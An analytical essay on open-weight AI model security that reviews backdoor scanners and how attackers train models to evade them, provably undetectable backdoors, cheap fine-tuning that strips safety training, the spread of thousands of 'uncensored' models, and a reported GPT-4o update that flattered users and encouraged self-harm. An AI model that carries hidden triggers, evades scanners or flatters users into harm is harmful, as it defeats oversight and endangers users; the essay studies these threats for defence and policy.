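The false-alarm figures come from tests on very few models. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still pass 13 clean models in a row about 5% of the time. Even a much lower false-alarm rate would be a nuisance on a site where people share models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scanner that caught every backdoor and flagged 1% of clean models would raise about ten false alarms for each real case. Tanveer's scanner labeled every clean model "suspicious" and gave the same label to the one backdoored model it missed, so users couldn't use that label to tell them apart.

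In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) rank prompts instead of declaring a model clean or backdoored. They train a trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal signals on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way for eight models with planted backdoors. On a scale where 1 means a perfect top ten, the method scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with 0.02 or less for a random order. However, the researchers made sure the pool included a few groups close to the triggers, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do.

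### What the scanners miss

Most of these tests used short, fixed phrases as triggers, although a trigger can also be a topic, a style or a situation. Microsoft says its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of this in a backdoored model of their own. BAIT, an earlier scanner that looks for a fixed harmful reply, raises false alarms and misses backdoors in models that write code, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026). Zingg and colleagues say that detectors often fail when the poisoning needs no trigger.

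A defender may also have to know what harm to look for. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, argues that the search is otherwise impossible, because a model contains countless harmless rules that look like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish if the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". Microsoft's scanner proposes triggers without knowing the harmful behaviour, but its last step tests whether a candidate trigger produces a fixed reply or insecure code. To catch a model that quietly praises one politician, for example, somebody would first have to think of testing for that.

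Attackers can also train a model to evade a published scanner. Khilar trained eight backdoored models to pass the test, and it missed all eight. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change. Haselhorst and colleagues report that the adaptive attack they tried could not evade their own method without weakening the backdoor. But they tried only one type of attack, and a real attacker can keep changing a model and rerunning a public scanner until the model passes.

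Model size is another limit. Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion weights, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested none above 14 billion, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion. One weight-reading method that Khilar cites separated poisoned from clean add-ons perfectly at 1.5 billion weights, but at 7 billion it scored 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. TrojAI, an American research programme on backdoor attacks, also concluded that analysing weights works best on smaller models.

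Even a successful scan doesn't explain how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when they met a trigger. Internal features showed almost without error whether the trigger was present, but the features that detected it did not necessarily control the switch. Khilar reset every weight that the scanner had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the scanner had found traces of the trigger in weights that the backdoor mostly didn't depend on. Freund could identify the files that did the damage in xz Utils, but nobody can yet reliably identify the responsible parts of a model.

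### Backdoors that no scanner can find

Some backdoors may be impossible for any scanner to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The first applies to any classifier. A malicious developer can build in a check for a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message, so that the model misbehaves only on inputs that carry a valid one. Someone who can only send inputs and read the answers has no practical way to find even one such input, but someone with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

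The second result holds even if the auditor has the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models, called random Fourier feature networks. In these networks, the developer draws the first layer of weights at random and trains only the next layer. A malicious developer draws those random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern.

Both versions can be pictured as clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The honest version's points scatter like random noise, while the malicious version's points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, but only along one secret direction. The developer can use this direction to alter any input slightly and change the model's answer. An auditor who doesn't know the direction would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to tell the two clouds apart. Cryptographers believe no efficient method exists,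 because the problem is closely related to others that have resisted attack for decades. If they are right, having the weights doesn't help the auditor at all, and λ is 1.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a version for simple networks of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. This version relies on the difficulty of a different problem, sparse principal component analysis. Khilar mentions later papers that extend undetectability to some image models and to a class of deeper networks, where even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor.

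All of these results assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. A stranger who posts poisoned documents has to rely on ordinary training to install the backdoor. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that poisoned data can install only a trigger that the model can learn through training, and that an auditor with the weights should be able to reconstruct any learnable trigger. The impossibility results therefore apply more to a dishonest developer, or to someone who tampers with the weights before passing them on, than to an outsider who poisons the data.

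### Searching with the weights and without them

None of these experiments measures λ directly. To do that, researchers would have to give the same backdoored models to two equally skilled teams, only one of which had the weights. A few results give a rough idea of λ.

Full access to the weights helped somewhat when Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their Microsoft scanner, which uses that access, with BAIT on some of the same models. BAIT works from the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words, which a hosted service could reveal without releasing the weights. In one family of Llama models, BAIT detected 77% of the backdoors and the Microsoft scanner detected 83%. In a family of small Qwen models, the figures were 43% and 67%. On the smallest models, from the Gemma family, BAIT failed to finish within 24 hours.

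For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, to test ways of finding triggers. Three methods that use the weights to refine prompts repeatedly never recovered the planted trigger and kept finding ordinary jailbreaks instead. In the accompanying essay, Hughes and colleagues report that another method recovered the trigger 42% of the time by measuring how each word affects the model's reliance on the weights behind its refusals.

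The most successful method did not need the weights. It tried candidate triggers one by one and recovered the real one wherever the backdoor was effective. But the researchers had included the planted trigger among the roughly 24,000 candidates, so the test showed only that a correct guess stands out. It did not show that a defender would guess the trigger. Trying each candidate on about 150 prompts takes 3.6 million attempts. Anyone with the weights can run these on their own computer, whereas a hosted provider could charge for each attempt or block the account. The method quickly becomes impractical for longer triggers, since a vocabulary of 49,152 pieces allows 2.4 billion pairs.

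*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a search method that needs fewer resources and doesn't require the weights. It feeds each of the model's replies back to it as the next prompt. This set off a backdoor in about 2% of rounds and raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds with clean models. The method found nothing in one of the six backdoored models.

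Zingg and colleagues conclude that publishing weights and data does not meaningfully help to detect poisoned models. That seems too pessimistic for simple backdoors, since Microsoft's scanner found 41 of 47 and can't run without the model files. But the provider of a hosted model also has the files and can run the same scanner. Outsiders therefore gain most from published weights when they don't trust the developer to look for backdoors or to report what it finds. But a dishonest developer is also best placed to plant a backdoor that no scanner can detect.

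## What happens to a flaw found after the weights have been copied?

Finding a jailbreak or a backdoor makes a model safer only if somebody repairs the copies that people use. The provider of a hosted model can do this for everyone at once. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading from Hugging Face over three million times a month.

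### The arithmetic of a frozen copy

Anderson assumed that programmers fix flaws as soon as someone finds them. He didn't calculate what happens to a copy that nobody repairs, but his equations can be applied to one. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose a model has k = 10. Its developer tests it for 10,000 hours before publishing the weights and fixes every flaw found in that time. The failure rate at release is k/t = 10/10,000, or one failure per 1,000 hours of searching. The public then tests the model for another 990,000 hours, which brings the total to a million.

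If every copy received each fix immediately, the failure rate would fall to 10/1,000,000, or one failure per 100,000 hours. A frozen copy still fails once per 1,000 hours because it receives none of the fixes from public testing.

The testing also produces a list of flaws. In the appendix to his 2005 chapter, Anderson sets the rate at which flaws disappear equal to the failure rate, so the number found between hour 10,000 and hour 1,000,000 is

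∫ (10/t) dt = 10 ln(1,000,000/10,000) = 10 ln 100 ≈ 46

If the testers publish these 46 flaws, anyone with a frozen copy can use them without searching at all.

| Copy | Average search for a new attacker | Published flaws that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Any copy at release | 1,000 hours | 0 |
| Repaired copy after public testing | 100,000 hours | 0 |
| Frozen copy after public testing | 1,000 hours | About 46 |

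Removing the 46 flaws makes the repaired copy a hundred times more reliable, so they account for 99% of the frozen copy's failure rate. Much of the public effort would also be wasted if the testers worked separately on frozen copies, because they would hit the same 46 flaws about 990 times in total.

For a frozen copy, attackers and defenders no longer gain equally from testing. Rescorla worried that when flaws are published, unpatched software "becomes trivial to attack", as Anderson puts it, and this describes a frozen copy well. If testers kept the 46 flaws secret, a new attacker would still have to search for 1,000 hours on average, but the copy would be no safer than it was at release.

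Testing makes a frozen copy more reliable only if it happens before release. To make the frozen copy as reliable as the repaired one, the developer would have to do all one million hours of testing before publishing the weights.

The number 46 doesn't apply literally to jailbreaks. If millions of working prompts exploit the same few weaknesses, there may be far fewer flaws to publish, but each would be much more useful to attackers.

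### Does a repair remove the flaw or hide it?

A developer can try to repair a model by fine-tuning it on examples of correct behaviour. Another method, unlearning, trains the model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to make a certain poison. Both are much cheaper than training a new model, but they are unreliable, and Zingg and colleagues report that they sometimes only make the flaw harder to find.

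Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, come to a similar conclusion about unlearning. They cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading unlearning methods. Even if the knowledge is gone, a user can put it back by pasting a document into the prompt. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai. Z.ai publishes the weights of its GLM models, so it has little reason to exaggerate how hard open models are to repair.

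Researchers often report that their new defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them, and leading methods have repeatedly failed within dozens. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually based on several examples, so the gap between these results is smaller than it looks. The defences that lasted longer tended to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

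These tests cover deliberate attempts to undo the repair. A hidden flaw may be harmless enough for an honest user who never changes the weights, but a law firm that fine-tunes a repaired model on its own contracts could undo the repair by accident. Tse and colleagues point out that even ordinary training data can weaken a model's safeguards.

Developers can also edit particular facts in a model in only minutes. Some researchers have suggested using this to give models false beliefs about dangerous procedures. Casper and colleagues warn that such edits don't carry over reliably to other situations and can disturb related knowledge. For example, a model with a false belief about one step of a procedure might still give the correct step if asked differently.

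Zingg and colleagues think the only way to be certain a vulnerability is gone is to retrain the model from scratch, though they give no figure for the cost. Retraining also takes time. If a training run takes two months and testers report one serious jailbreak a week, they will have reported about eight more by the time the developer has fixed the first.

Software users also wait for fixes, because testing and shipping each one costs money and, as Anderson notes, vendors release several together. But retraining a model produces an entirely new set of weights, which may have new flaws, whereas Anderson assumes that a fix adds none. Much of the testing has to be repeated, and some of the old jailbreaks may still work.

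Software fixes can be incomplete too. *P2Patch* (2026) lists known vulnerabilities whose official fixes left another path to the same fault. Developers later closed some of these paths, but others were still open in August 2026. Some are in parts of the program that attackers may be unable to reach, so they aren't necessarily exploitable. In one project, the gap lasted only 13 days, but two releases included it. Still, a programmer can check the code to see whether a path is closed, while a developer who has repaired a model mostly has to try more prompts.

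### How a fix reaches other people's copies

The developer of an open-weight model can upload a corrected version and announce it, but has no equivalent of the app stores and automatic updaters that deliver software fixes. Zingg and colleagues note that someone who runs a model offline may never hear about the new version.

A fix may also be incompatible with a modified copy. Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned version 1 of a model to summarise patient records, and the developer then releases a safer version 1.1. The hospital's changes and the developer's changes affect the same weights, so the hospital can't simply install the update. It may have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing on version 1.1.

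Products built on a flawed model need the fix too, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review, says developers of open-weight models can't guarantee that users will adopt updates.

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Releasing a safer version of the original model does not change these modified copies.

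Better records of which models came from which could help honest users. Researchers have developed ways to work out from the weights alone which model another came from. A hosting site could use them to warn the owners of every model descended from a flawed one. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat such methods with some effort, but a company that wants to hear about flaws has no reason to.

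### What withdrawing a model achieves

If a developer can't repair the copies, it can at least stop distributing the model. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded the model and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. Nobody had shown that WizardLM 2 was dangerous, but if the test had found a serious flaw, the deletion would have come too late to stop the flawed model from spreading.

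In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B, a huge collection of images used to train models such as the 2022 image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, included child abuse images. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) quotes their recommendation that developers stop distributing models trained on it "where feasible". LAION-5B's creators later released a cleaned version, but this didn't change models already trained on the original. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised the new version and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

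In August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. It described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained research models, so it may not have been a response to Thiel. IEEE Spectrum found that the model was still available on another site, Civitai, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Comfy-Org has since put an archive copy back on Hugging Face, with a hash that it says is identical to the original's. Users can check the hash to avoid tampered copies, but also to confirm that they have a genuine copy of the withdrawn model.

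In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to produce likenesses of real people. People had used many of these models to make sexual images without consent. Researchers found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models under the ban. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found copies of more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, often under names like "Test model". Volunteers had also built a website where people could look up a deleted model and find the new copy.

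About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on one site, and others may have been elsewhere. But the ban made them harder to find, because searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name no longer turned up the model. This fits the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says that removing a model from hosting sites is a significant barrier for many casual users but doesn't stop determined ones. Civitai had given people notice before deleting the models, which helped the volunteers save them.

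### Software that nobody patches

A defender of open weights can fairly object that much software stays unpatched for years. A well-known recent example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to record their activity. Researchers disclosed it in December 2021, attackers began exploiting it immediately, and the maintainers released a fixed version within days.

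Vulnerable versions made up 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 and 13% almost three years after the flaw was discovered, according to figures from the software security company Sonatype that SC Media reported. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) found that the share was still about 13% in 2025, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. Among the ten countries with the most developers, it ranged from 8% in France and Brazil to 29% in India.

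Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. A computer that downloads the same old version every night counts hundreds of times a year, while a program that someone installed in 2020 and never touched again doesn't count. Sonatype also sells tools for finding vulnerable components, so it benefits if companies worry about them. Still, the figures show that many people don't move to a fixed version even when it is free and the danger is well known.

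Sonatype's explanations would also apply to models. Developers often keep using the version they started with, and may not know that their program includes Log4j through another component. Some updates also require a lot of work. Sonatype says a flaw in Commons-lang 2.6, another Java component, is fixed only in a newer, incompatible line. In the months after that fix came out, 99.88% of downloads were still vulnerable versions. The hospital with a fine-tuned model would similarly have to choose between rebuilding something that works and keeping a known flaw.

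Suppose that 13% of the copies in the earlier example stay frozen, while the other 87% receive every fix. The average failure rate is then

0.13/1,000 + 0.87/100,000 ≈ 1/7,200

The average copy has become about seven times more reliable since release, instead of a hundred times. The unpatched copies cause 94% of the failures, so even a small minority of them can cancel much of the benefit that Anderson's model predicts for software.

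Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for how quickly users of open-weight models switch to corrected versions. It would be hard to calculate because every version of a language model probably has some jailbreaks, so researchers can't label each one as vulnerable or fixed, as they can with Log4j.

A larger difference is that people using open-source software can usually install a fix, while a jailbreak in an open-weight model often has no reliable fix. Sonatype found that about 95% of the vulnerable components people downloaded had a safer version available, and only about 0.5% had no fix. Most of the risk came from people who had not installed an existing fix.

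### Filters and old age

People who run a model can add a filter to make it safer without changing its weights, much as a company can block an attack at its firewall before patching the software behind it. A developer can update the filter without retraining the model, and the same filter can often work with fine-tuned copies because it only needs to read the text going in and out. If an attacker finds a new way to hide instructions in emails, for example, a hospital could install a filter that looks for them while it waits for a better model.

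Tse and colleagues say that such filters help prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated attackers, and give companies something to build on. Filters may even help with backdoors nobody has found. Zingg and colleagues mention a theoretical result that software wrapped around a model can remove the effect of some poisoning attacks without detecting them. But someone has to install and update the filter, and anyone who controls the model can switch it off.

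Old models also fall out of use. Comfy-Org describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several generations behind and says it keeps the copy for uses such as testing older models. People who switch to a newer model because it writes better or draws better hands leave the old model's flaws behind, including flaws they have never heard of. This switching may do more to remove flawed models from ordinary use than any patch could.

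It works less well when people value an old model for its lack of safeguards. ABC News described the version of Stable Diffusion that Runway removed as "older and lightly filtered", and Stanford had called it the most popular model for generating explicit images. An old model also keeps its abilities, so a copy that can help someone attack a hospital's software today can do the same in five years, unless the hospital has fixed the software by then.

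### Differences of degree and of kind

The lack of an update channel is a difference of degree between open-weight models and open-source software, because hosting sites could notify people about flawed models and companies could agree to check for corrected versions, as they do for software. The unreliability of repairs may also turn out to be a difference of degree, if researchers find better ways to repair models.

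Like open weights and open-source software, closed-source programs can't be recalled once customers have copies. Anyone who kept an old Windows disc still has the flaws that were on it. Anderson was comparing open and closed programs that customers ran on their own computers. His λ covers how easily people can find flaws, but the choice between publishing a model's weights and hosting it also determines who can repair them.

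The clearest difference in kind between open-source software and open-weight models is who suffers when a copy goes unpatched. Each time someone updates Log4j, attackers have fewer potential victims, but someone who wants a model's help to harm other people needs only one old copy, even if 99.9% of users install the fix.

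## Who is the defender when the person holding the weights is the misuser?

Anderson's model assumes that whoever controls a copy of a program wants its flaws fixed. With an AI model, whether the person running it wants a flaw fixed depends on the flaw and on who that person is.

### Flaws sorted by victim

Zingg and colleagues classify attackers by their access. Someone who jailbreaks a model and someone who hides instructions in a web page belong to the same class, because both influence the model only through its input. Sorting flaws by victim puts these two attackers in different classes.

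| Flaw | Who suffers | Who controls the copy | Would they install a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection against a company's assistant | The company and its customers | The company | Yes |
| Backdoor in a downloaded model | The company that runs it and its customers | The company | Yes |
| Leak of a company's data from a model it fine-tuned | The company and the people in the data | The company | Yes |
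| Leak of personal data from the original training text | The people in the text | Anyone who downloads the model | Not if they want the data |
| Jailbreak of a company's public chatbot | The company, and perhaps others | The company | Usually |
| Jailbreak of one's own copy for fraud or weapons | People who may never have used the model | The misuser | No |
| Sexual images of real people without consent | The people shown | Whoever makes the images | No |

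Prompt injections, backdoors and leaks of a company's own data resemble ordinary vulnerabilities. If hidden instructions in an email make a hospital's assistant forward patient records to a stranger, the hospital has reason to report the attack, install a filter and switch to a better model when one comes out. Public scrutiny can therefore help the hospital much as Anderson described, to the extent that developers can repair models at all.

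The risk that a model leaks its training data varies more from case to case. Zingg and colleagues report that attacks that test whether a model was trained on a particular person's data are generally weak against large general-purpose models, and that access to the weights makes them only slightly stronger. The attacks work better against fine-tuned models. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records therefore has more reason to worry than the original developer, but it can keep the model on its own servers and decide who uses it.

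The two rows about jailbreaks can involve the same prompt. A bank that runs an open-weight model as a public chatbot will block a prompt that gets the model to help with fraud. A fraudster who downloads the same model can keep using that prompt.

Ordinary software can also harm people who don't control it. Criminals sometimes take over thousands of badly protected home cameras and use them to flood a website with traffic. The cameras' owners may never notice, so they have little reason to install a fix. But they have no reason to refuse one either, so the manufacturer can solve the problem with automatic updates. That wouldn't work on a fraudster running an open-weight model, who would turn the updates off.

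Labels on AI-generated images have the same weakness. Tse and colleagues note that a hosted service can label everything it produces, but someone running a model locally can remove the labels. Someone faking a photograph of a politician would remove them, even if an advertising agency might leave them on.

### The average copy and the worst copy

In an invented example, 1,000 hospitals each run a copy of the same model to read their email. Repairing a copy reduces successful prompt injections from an average of one a year to one every 100 years. A fraudster wants the model's help with a scam, and the repair increases the time needed to jailbreak a copy from one hour to 100 hours.

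| Share of copies repaired | Successful prompt injections a year, all hospitals | Fraudster's quickest jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1 hour |
| 50% | 505 | 1 hour |
| 90% | 109 | 1 hour |
| 99% | 20 | 1 hour |
| 100% | 10 | 100 hours |

Each hospital that updates its copy prevents about one attack a year, whatever the other hospitals do, so the harm to hospitals depends on how secure the average copy is. The fraudster picks the copy that is easiest to misuse, so updates don't affect the scam until every old copy is gone, including any the fraudster has kept.

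Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes between systems whose reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts and those whose reliability depends on the smallest effort, the weakest link. The hospitals' total losses depend on the sum, while protection against the fraudster depends on the weakest link. But the fraudster wants the safeguard to fail, unlike a farmer who neglects his part of a flood wall and doesn't want a flood, so the usual remedies for neglect, such as reminders, subsidies or easier updates, don't apply.

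The copy with the weakest safeguards matters only if a misuser can find it, run it and get useful help from it. An old model with no safeguards is little use to a criminal if it can't do the job. The relevant measure is therefore the total money and effort needed to find, run and jailbreak the easiest copy that can do the job.

### When the misuser doesn't need a jailbreak

Someone with the weights can also train the safeguards away. Suppose this takes ten hours of work. In Anderson's model with k = 10, finding a jailbreak takes the same ten hours on average after 100 hours of testing and repair. Further testing still protects the bank's chatbot, because the bank's customers can't alter its weights. But it doesn't slow a fraudster with a private copy, who will remove the safeguards instead. If someone has published a modified copy, the fraudster only has to download it.

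Removing a model's safety training has long been cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early experiment in which researchers did this to a 70-billion-weight model from Meta's Llama 2 family for at most a couple of hundred dollars' worth of computing. Tse and colleagues say that altering the largest current models takes more computing and skill. But only one person has to do it, because they can then share the altered model with everyone else.

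Many people have deliberately removed the safeguards from open-weight models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts about 3,500 such modified models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with about 8,200 copies of such models compressed to make them easier to run. In late 2025 someone released a tool that automated the removal, and the number of new modified models rose from about 90 a month to about 340.

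These figures are approximate. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the search results without checking its accuracy by hand, and counted entries on the site, which may include duplicates. It didn't cover other sites or private copies. Still, Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, gives a similar figure of about 7,000 from a simple search of the same site. 10a Labs also cites a survey in which about 8,600 modified models complied with roughly three quarters of unsafe requests. Evidently, either some safeguards survive modification or the models were modified poorly.

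The number of modified models doesn't show how many are dangerous. About 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found have between three and eight billion weights, which makes them small enough to run on a laptop and far weaker than the best open-weight models. Removing a safeguard also doesn't give a model new abilities. Zingg and colleagues say that fine-tuning can add some dangerous abilities, but that a model's initial training limits how much it can add. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for tests of what an open-weight model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

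Most people who want a model without safeguards do not clearly intend harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use such models, and classified a quarter as openly malicious. The rest could serve harmful or legitimate purposes, and general chatbots were the largest group. Novelists and security researchers can have good reasons to want a model that refuses less.

The number of these programs began to climb in mid-2025, months before the surge in modified models. 10a Labs points out that modified models had become easier to install by then, and concludes that convenience matters more than supply. If so, making modified models harder to find could reduce casual misuse. Three accounts produced about half of the repackaged copies, so a hosting site could remove many at once. But one of these accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs says copies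 of its models persist elsewhere, though it doesn't say how many.

According to Casper and colleagues, people who make synthetic child sexual abuse images most often use modified open-weight image models. In his talk, Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. It found that offenders prefer these models because they run offline, where there is little chance of moderation or detection.

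*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which opposes restrictions on open weights, objects that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. This is true of some hosted models, because providers let customers fine-tune them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed a closed model's protections by fine-tuning it. But the altered model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can examine it, delete it and close the customer's account. Removing safeguards is also far cheaper when the weights are public.

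### Copy protection and pay television

Security engineers have had to defend devices against their owners before. In lecture slides on smart cards, Bellovin (2009) asks, "What if your enemy is supposed to own it?" For instance, a passenger could gain by altering the balance stored on the fare card they carry, and a pay-television subscriber could gain by unlocking more channels on the decoder they keep at home.

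Software companies had the same problem with copying. Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how vendors in the 1980s tried to tie each program to one computer. Some required a dongle, a small device the customer attached to the machine. Others hid part of the program where ordinary copying would miss it. Hobbyists removed the checks for fun and competed to publish unprotected versions as soon as possible after a program's release.

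Paying customers often used the unprotected versions too, because they were easier to back up and generally more reliable. A modified model can similarly attract honest users who are tired of needless refusals. Their demand gives people a reason to keep making and sharing copies, which misusers can download.

Anderson concludes that hobbyists will always break a software protection scheme eventually, unless some critical part of the program runs where they can't copy it. Most vendors of mass-market software gave up on technical protection and turned to the law. It was often worth the cost to sue large companies, but not individuals over a few dollars.

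Security updates later gave companies another reason to pay. Anderson writes that running unlicensed software became crazy once Microsoft began issuing regular patches in 2003. Customers wanted those patches because the flaws endangered their own computers. A model developer can't win over a misuser with safety updates, because the misuser is better off without them.

Vendors eventually moved much of their software onto their own servers. Anderson had predicted in 2008 that this might be the ultimate copy protection, since a customer can't "freeze the version you're running" or use it offline. The software industry's most effective answer to customers who altered their copies was therefore to stop giving them complete copies. A developer can do the same with an AI model by hosting it, but not once it has published the weights.

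Pay television shows how far an owner may go to avoid an update. Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV* lists a "deactivation blocker" for one generation of Sky's viewing cards among other pirate devices. The name suggests that it stopped Sky from switching off a card. A broadcaster can still make old cards useless by issuing new ones and changing the encryption, because a card must be able to decode the current signal. The developer of an open-weight model lacks this advantage, because a downloaded model needs nothing more from its developer to keep working.

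The comparison between software piracy and model misuse is weaker on harm. Piracy costs a vendor sales, and the loss depends on how many people use pirated copies. Anderson says some copying was even good for business, because people who liked a pirated program often bought it later. A vendor can therefore accept a protection scheme that stops most customers from copying. Stopping most small frauds likewise prevents most of the damage. But if a model could help one person cause an epidemic, a safeguard that stops 99% of misusers might still not be enough.

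### What protects the victims

Supporters of open weights can reply that most people who download a model mean no harm. This is surely true, and it matters when weighing a release's benefits against its harms. Suppose a million people hold a model and one in 100,000 uses it for fraud. If each of the ten fraudsters steals $50,000 a year, the annual loss is 50 cents per holder, and the model's benefits could easily be worth more. But if one of the ten could use the model to start an epidemic, the harm could outweigh those benefits.

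A misuser may also lack skill or equipment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, but remains concerned about highly motivated ones. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into four groups:

- Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on jailbreaks and tools that others have published.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine.
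- Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build larger systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to a developer's.

Tse and colleagues think the largest models are a risk mainly in the hands of well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes so much computing power. But they also warn that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users. Those users would still need the hardware to run the modified copy, so hardware is a more lasting obstacle than skill for someone working alone, at least until a smaller model can do the same job. A misuser who lacks the hardware may still be able to rent computers or pay for access to a modified model that somebody else runs. 10a Labs describes one company that openly sells such access.

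The company that sells access is easier to regulate than an anonymous user. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes product liability for businesses that deploy modified models, along with criminal and civil liability for foreseeable harm. The history of copy protection suggests that this would work best against businesses that can be located and have something to lose. The paper also proposes limits on computing power for unverified training runs. But it says that removing safeguards takes negligible computing power, so such limits would probably not prevent this.

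Other defences work whatever model the misuser has. A bank can delay a suspicious transfer without knowing how the fraudster wrote the email. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for stricter screening in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* The police can investigate a crime without access to the model that helped the criminal.

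With these defences, somebody again controls the system under attack and can keep improving it. Their incentive to do so depends on whom an attack would harm. The bank may lose money if a fraud succeeds, so it has a reason to update its checks. A DNA company pays for screening that mostly benefits strangers, so it may do too little unless the law requires more. Tse and colleagues give mandatory DNA checks as an example of what they call societal resilience, or how well a society can withstand and recover from harm done with AI. They argue that an acceptable release depends on this resilience as well as on the model, so the same weights could be safe enough to publish one year but too dangerous another.

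Some crimes give defenders few chances to intervene. Someone who uses a downloaded model to make sexual images of a neighbour doesn't have to order supplies or move money through a bank, and the police may hear about it only after the images have spread.

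## Can a model be made safe enough before release that later repair matters less?

If nobody can reliably repair a released model, its developer has to make it safe before publishing the weights. The developer can control what the model learns and test what someone intent on misuse could turn it into. Training the model to refuse is not enough, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

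### Leaving knowledge out

A jailbreak does less harm if the model lacks the information the attacker wants. Developers can try to ensure this by removing documents on a dangerous subject from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained some models on all the data and others on a version without documents related to biological threats.

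The filter has two stages. First, a program keeps every document that contains fewer than two terms from a list that includes words such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents pass. A small language model then checks the rest and discards those that look dangerous, so ordinary biology lessons can stay in. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training required. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more listed terms.

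O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with fairly harmless questions on related biology. A model can score well on such tests without knowing the biology. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

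The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted the attack, withstanding more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, so a law firm that fine-tunes a filtered model on its contracts is unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

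O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The research dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset might take rarer expertise, although only one person has to do the work, as with removing refusals.

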